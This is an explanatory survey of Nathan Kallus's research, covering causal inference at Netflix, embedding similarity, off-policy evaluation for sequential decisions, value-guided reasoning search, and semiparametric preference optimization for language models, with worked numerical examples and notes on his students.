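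Some questions cannot be tested with an A/B test. In June 2026 Kallus and five colleagues published a blog post, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, about software that helps analysts work with observational data. Netflix has since open-sourced the software, according to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026). The analyst supplies the data and a plan, and the software estimates the effect, critiques its own work, writes a report and suggests next steps. It is meant to take over repetitive tasks such as sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

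### Similarity and recommendations

Recommendation systems often represent each film and each viewer as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They predict a viewer's interest in a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Engineers commonly judge how alike two films are by the angle between their lists, a measure called cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this measure can give arbitrary results. For example, two films with the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0, because the lists are at right angles. Multiplying the first entry by 3 for every film and dividing it by 3 for every viewer leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.8. Under one common training method, both versions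 are equally good solutions, and in an extreme case every film is similar only to itself. Another common method gives a unique answer, though not necessarily a useful one. The proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers expect deep neural networks to have similar problems or worse. They suggest training a model on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing its predictions instead of its embeddings.

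Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. They fitted a model of daily choices to data on two million users and about 7,000 titles. In simulations, returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier reduced engagement by 4 percent, recommending the most popular titles to everyone reduced it by 12 percent, and recommending titles at random reduced it by 16 percent. Most of the extra viewing came from matching titles to the right people rather than from displaying them, and titles of middling popularity benefited most. The estimates depend on a form of ignorability, the assumption that hidden tastes did not influence which titles the system showed after accounting for the recorded features. A randomized experiment gave the model some support, as its predictions of how viewers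 switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. The paper discloses that five of its six authors, including Kallus, were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company. The paper has since appeared in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*, according to the reference list in Aridor and colleagues.

### The textbook and the Cornell group

Victor Chernozhukov, Christian Hansen, Kallus, Martin Spindler and Vasilis Syrgkanis wrote the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024). It is for advanced students and applied researchers who want to use machine learning to estimate the effects of actions. It covers causal inference as well as prediction methods such as random forests and neural networks.

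Most doctoral graduates of Kallus's group became professors. Angela Zhou, co-author of the papers on hidden confounding and fairness, completed a doctorate in operations research and did postdoctoral work at Berkeley. Zhou is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California and studies automated decisions in public services, including food assistance and help for homeless people. Xiaojie Mao earned a doctorate in statistics in 2021 under Kallus and Madeleine Udell. Mao is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University and works on data with measurement errors, omitted variables and missing values. Yichun Hu, who also has a doctorate in operations research, stayed at Cornell as an assistant professor in its business school and studies the statistical limits of learning decisions from data.

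The stored copy of Kallus's home page lists Masatoshi Uehara's first post as assistant professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin. Uehara's work with Kallus includes methods for estimating how an action affects the high and low ends of a range of outcomes, not just the average. The page also lists Michele Santacatterina as a former postdoctoral researcher who left for an assistant professorship.

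Andrew Bennett completed a computer science doctorate under Kallus in 2023 and then became a machine-learning researcher at Morgan Stanley. He and Kallus had developed flexible methods for using instrumental variables. Such methods are biased when each experiment is small, and the splitting technique that Bibaut and colleagues devised removes this bias.

Kallus advises Miruna Oprescu, a doctoral student in computer science, according to the Krell Institute's *Miruna Oprescu*. Oprescu studies cause and effect in data spread over space and time, such as climate and health records, and did a placement at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2024. Brian Cho, whom Kallus advises jointly with Raaz Dwivedi, works on causal inference and experimental design, especially for healthcare and policy. Oprescu, Cho and Kallus wrote a 2025 NeurIPS paper on experiments in which some people do not follow their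 assigned treatment. The home page also listed Su Jia as a current member in December 2025.

Kaiwen Wang was also on that list but has since moved to OpenAI. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes Wang as a researcher in "Safety RL" at OpenAI. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Wang's listed interests are protecting models against deliberate attacks and finding training methods that make them behave as intended. Before graduate school, Wang spent two years at Facebook building its reinforcement learning platform. At Cornell Tech, Wang researched reinforcement learning, causal inference and language models.

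## Reinforcement learning and language models, 2019 to 2026

Most of the work described so far concerns single decisions, such as one order or one prescription. From 2019, Kallus worked with Masatoshi Uehara, then at Harvard, on sequences of decisions, such as a doctor adjusting a dose at every visit, where each adjustment affects the patient's condition at the next. They studied off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do using data collected under another. A hospital could use it to assess a new dosing rule without trying it on patients.

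### Why long sequences are hard

The obvious approach is to reweight past data, as in inverse propensity weighting, but the weights multiply over several steps. Suppose doctors toss a coin between a high and a low dose at every visit, and the new policy always gives the high dose. After one visit, half of the patients have followed the new policy, and each gets a weight of 2. After ten visits, only one patient in 1,024 has followed it, with a weight of 1,024. With 10,000 patients, the estimate would depend on the outcomes of about ten.

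A smaller change in policy only delays the problem. If the new policy gives the high dose 60 percent of the time instead of 50, then after 100 visits the 10,000 records provide only about as much information as 200 would.

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) avoids the multiplication by assuming that the process is memoryless, meaning that what happens next may depend on the patient's current state and dose but not on how the patient got there. The weight is then the ratio of how often the new and old policies lead to a given state and dose at a given visit. If 30 percent of patients would be in a certain state and on the high dose at visit ten under the new policy, against 15 percent under the old one, the weight is 2, with no multiplication over the earlier visits.

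The second ingredient is a prediction called a q-function. It gives the total future reward if a patient in state s receives dose a now and the new policy takes over afterwards. Averaging q over the doses the new policy would choose gives v, the predicted value of being in state s. The estimator combines the two ingredients:

estimate = average of { v₁(s₁) + Σ w_t · [ r_t + v_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − q_t(s_t, a_t) ] }

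Here r_t is the reward at visit t and w_t is the weight. The term in square brackets is the difference between what happened at a visit and what q predicted, and the weighted sum of these differences corrects the original prediction.

In an example with a single visit, doctors again toss a coin, the new policy always gives the high dose, and the true average benefit of that dose is 10. The correct weight is 2 for patients who got the high dose and 0 for the rest.

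| Predicted benefit | Weight used | Average correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (wrong) | 2 (right) | ½ × 2 × 3 = 3 | 10 |
| 10 (right) | 3 (wrong) | 0 | 10 |
| 7 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5 | 11.5 |

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is correct if either the prediction or the weight is correct. If both are wrong, its error is the product of their errors. Here the prediction is off by 3 and the weight is 50 percent too high, so the estimate is off by 1.5.

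Because the errors multiply, each ingredient can be fairly rough. Kallus and Uehara prove that the estimator is efficient if both errors shrink at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of records. An efficient estimator has the lowest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions. With 10,000 records, errors of about a tenth in each ingredient would leave an error of about a hundredth in the result, roughly the size of ordinary sampling error. This is useful because the errors of flexible machine-learning methods often shrink slowly as data is added. Kallus and Uehara fit the ingredients on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that overfitting does not distort the estimate.

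They were the first to work out this limit for memoryless processes, and showed that existing estimators could fall short of it. But the method needs records that fully describe the patient's state. Hidden confounding, for example from an unrecorded illness, can make both ingredients wrong.

The problem gets harder as sequences get longer, which researchers call the "curse of horizon". Kallus and Uehara returned to it a month later in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019). *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026), which concerns weights of this kind, still cites at least seven of their joint papers.

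### From doses to tokens

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the reply is also a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes at the end, when someone judges the reply or checks the answer.

Kallus, Uehara and others took an early step in this direction with "Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning" (2024). The paper shows how to learn a policy from a fixed set of comparisons between sequences, with a guarantee on the result, but it assumes that how rewards turn into preferences is known.

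Two papers at NeurIPS 2025 used value estimates to improve how language models reason. *Q♯* presents a training method that learns the distribution of possible rewards rather than only the average, and proves that the method converges to the optimal policy under mild assumptions. On math problems, the method was more accurate than earlier value-based methods and stayed closer to the original model.

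In the other paper, *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Kaiwen Wang (Kallus's former student), Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues estimate the chance that an unfinished solution to a math problem will end in the right answer. For each of about 50,000 problems, they collected 14 solutions from four models of different sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had the smallest model finish it from each point. A program checked the answers. The researchers dropped the 10% of problems that the smallest model never solved, which left about 2.5 million completions labeled correct, incorrect or unfinished.

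They then trained a value model to predict the label from the text so far at any point in a solution. Earlier methods required a person or another model to grade every step, which is expensive when solutions run to more than 10,000 tokens, and it is often unclear what counts as a step.

The value model guides a search. With a budget of four, the search keeps two partial solutions, extends each in two ways by 4,096 tokens, scores the four results, and keeps the best two. It repeats this until the solutions are finished, then chooses the answer by a vote weighted by their scores.

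The test used 120 problems from four US high school competitions. The small 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 19.4 percent on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts raised this to 39.7 percent, and the guided search with the same budget reached 45.7 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the budget as 64, but the results table has 256.) Using the value model to weight the votes, without search, gave 43.2 percent, so more than half of the six-point gain came from better voting.

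The gain was about as large for a model with 7 billion parameters but fell to 1.4 points for one with 14 billion. On the 2025 edition of one competition, the search lowered the largest model's score from 67.0 percent to 59.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the small model's completions, which they had used to train the value model. They recommend training a new value model for stronger systems. They also report that the small model with search matched OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 41.0 percent, but the small model made 256 attempts to o3-mini's one.

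### Rewards and preferences

A program can check a math answer, but most other replies can't be checked this way, so developers ask people, or another model, which of two replies is better. They assume that each reply has a hidden reward, and that a function called the link function converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that people prefer one reply to the other.

The standard choice is the logistic link, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

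probability of preferring reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, mention other possible links, including the probit and Cauchy, and note that researchers still disagree about which describes people best. The choice of link affects what the same data imply. Suppose people prefer one reply to its alternative 90 percent of the time, and another reply to its alternative 60 percent of the time.

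| Link | Reward gap at 90 percent | Reward gap at 60 percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1.28 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| Logistic | 2.20 | 0.41 | 5.4 |
| Cauchy | 3.08 | 0.32 | 9.5 |

Only the ratio matters here, because each link has its own scale. The probit and logistic links give nearly the same ratio. Under the Cauchy link, people sometimes choose the worse reply even when the gap is large, so a 90 percent preference indicates a much larger gap.

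A wrong ratio leads to a wrong policy because training limits how far the model may move from where it started. For example, there might be two pairs of replies, with the original model equally likely to give either reply in each pair. If training with the logistic link produces a model that gives the better reply 90 percent of the time in one pair and 60 percent in the other, but the true link is Cauchy, the best model that moves the same distance would do so about 91 and 56 percent of the time. The loss is small in this example, but a real model has to get the relative sizes of many gaps right.

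### Learning without the link

Kallus addressed this problem in "Semiparametric Preference Optimization", a sole-authored paper from December 2025, revised in February 2026. It keeps the assumption that preferences depend on a difference in reward, but allows any increasing link function.

The model before preference training is the reference model, π_ref. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward whose divergence from π_ref stays within a budget, κ. The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but Kallus allows a whole family of measures, each defined by a function f. For the best policy, the following quantity equals the reward, apart from a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt x:

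h(x, y) = f′( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here f′ is the derivative of f. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when one subtracts the values for two replies to the same prompt, y₁ and y₀. The difference is the index:

t = h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀)

The probability that a person prefers y₁ is then Ψ(t), where Ψ is the unknown link function with the scale factor absorbed into it. This probability depends on the prompt and the two replies only through t, a number determined by the policy. Economists have studied such "single-index" models since the 1980s.

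With KL divergence, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1. The ones cancel, and the index becomes

t = log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − log[ π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x) ]

Suppose π_ref gives each reply a probability of 0.01, and the new policy gives 0.02 to y₁ and 0.005 to y₀. Then t is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. If Ψ is logistic, the policy implies that people prefer y₁ 80 percent of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method from 2023, adjusts the policy to make these implied percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It is the special case with KL divergence and a logistic Ψ.

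If Ψ is unknown, the data do not determine the scale of t, because doubling every t and stretching Ψ to match would fit the choices equally well. Economists usually want to estimate the parameters behind the index, so they add assumptions that identify them. Kallus needs only the policy, and the divergence budget already fixes the scale. After training, one adjusts how far the policy departs from π_ref until the divergence equals κ. This requires prompts but no further preference data.

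Kallus proposes three ways to learn the index.

For each candidate policy, the profile method (PSPO) finds the increasing curve Ψ that best fits the choices. It then picks the policy whose curve fits most closely. To fit the curve, it sorts the comparisons by t and averages neighboring preference rates wherever they fall as t increases. For example, if y₁ was preferred 50, 40 and 80 percent of the time in three equal-sized groups of comparisons, ordered by increasing t, the fitted values would be 45, 45 and 80 percent.

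The orthogonal method (OSPO) estimates the probability at each value of t by averaging people's choices in comparisons with similar values. Errors in these estimates affect the policy only through their squares and products, much as errors multiply in double reinforcement learning. The method does not determine the sign of t, and the wrong sign would produce the worst policy instead of the best, so a final step sets the sign by checking whether t rises or falls with people's choices.

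The ranking method (RSPO) uses pairs of comparisons instead of a curve. In one comparison the person preferred y₁, and in the other the person preferred y₀. Since Ψ is increasing, t should usually be higher in the first, and the method searches for the policy that gets this order right most often. This is more informative than checking whether t has the right sign in each comparison, because the sign shows which reply is better but not by how much.

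The ranking objective changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. Kallus replaces it with a smooth version that closely resembles DPO. If s is the index computed with the preferred reply as y₁, DPO minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^−s) over single comparisons, while the new version minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^−(s_i + s_j)) over pairs of comparisons. A batch of 16 comparisons yields 256 terms, and existing training code should need only a small change.

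### What the theory guarantees

Kallus proves that the learned policy approaches the best one within the budget as the number of comparisons grows, whatever the link. There is no result on how fast the profile method does so. For relatively simple families of policies, halving the guaranteed error of the other two methods takes about four times as much data. For one richer type of family, it takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonal method and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking method.

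The guarantees require the best policy to be among those the model can represent. They also assume an exact search for the best fit, which training a neural network only approximates. The smooth version of the ranking method has a weaker guarantee than the exact version.

The assumption that one link applies to every prompt is the most likely to fail. The gap in reward between two answers to an arithmetic question might equal the gap between two poems, yet people may be nearly unanimous about the arithmetic and divided over the poems. Kallus considers a looser model in which the link can vary, as long as people split evenly when the rewards are equal. In general, the data then show which reply is better but not by how much, so they are not enough to determine the best policy.

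### The experiments

Both experiments used simulated choices. The link was the average of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by an amount s. When s is 0, the link is an ordinary logistic curve. When s is 1.5, the highest value in the first experiment, people are almost indifferent to small gaps, but their preference strengthens sharply as the gap grows. They choose the better reply 56 percent of the time at a gap of 1 and 94 percent at a gap of 2.

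The first experiment had ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated it 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift s grew, DPO got worse. The smooth ranking method held up under small shifts but got worse under larger ones because it also uses a logistic formula. The shift barely affected the profile method, but its reward was lower. The orthogonal method performed best throughout.

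The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts. Another model scored the replies, and Kallus simulated preferences from the scores. DPO again did worse as the link function moved away from logistic, and the new methods were more robust. But this time the profile and orthogonal methods were noisy, and the ranking method was the most stable. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively.

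The orthogonal method has the better theory and performed better in the controlled test, but the ranking method looks like the more practical choice for language models. The experiments support the claim that DPO performs worse when the link is far from logistic. How often that happens with real people is still unknown, because no person made any of the choices in the experiments. If human preferences are close to logistic or probit, the benefit over DPO may be too small to justify the extra work.

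### A different approach to unknown links

Qining Zhang and Lei Ying of the University of Michigan had posted a method six months before Kallus's paper. It makes a small random change to the model's parameters, generates a batch of results with each version, and gets a judgment of which batch is better. It repeats the comparison several times and takes a majority vote. If the changed version wins, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. The method doesn't need the link because it doesn't use how much better one version is.

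It applies to more kinds of problem than Kallus's method, including robots and other systems whose surroundings change unpredictably. But it requires fresh comparisons at every step, while Kallus's method learns from a fixed set. It also guarantees less. In the later version, Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, prove that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy. Their limit on the remaining error is proportional to

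√d · ( √(H/T) + 1 / (√σ′(0) · N^¼) + √ε )

Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of each sequence, T the number of steps, and N the number of comparisons per step. σ′(0) is the slope of the link function where the rewards are equal, and ε reflects how hard it is to distinguish two similar policies using batches of a given size.

√d is about 24,000 for a model with 600 million parameters, although training only a small set of added parameters, as Kallus did, would reduce it. Larger batches reduce ε, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people are poor at judging large batches as a whole. The slope is a problem for links like those in Kallus's first experiment, where raising s from 0 to 1.5 cuts it from 1 to about 0.01 and makes the second term ten times larger. Zhang and Ying tested their method only on simulated preferences in standard reinforcement learning tasks, where it compared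 favorably with methods that assume a logistic link.

Kallus's approach seems better for training a language model on an existing set of human comparisons. Zhang and Ying's is better when the system is small and the developer can keep asking for new judgments.

### Public statements on AI safety

Kallus does not appear to have commented on AI safety, risk or governance in any talk, interview, post or open letter. The technical papers on preference training are not evidence of Kallus's views on those subjects.
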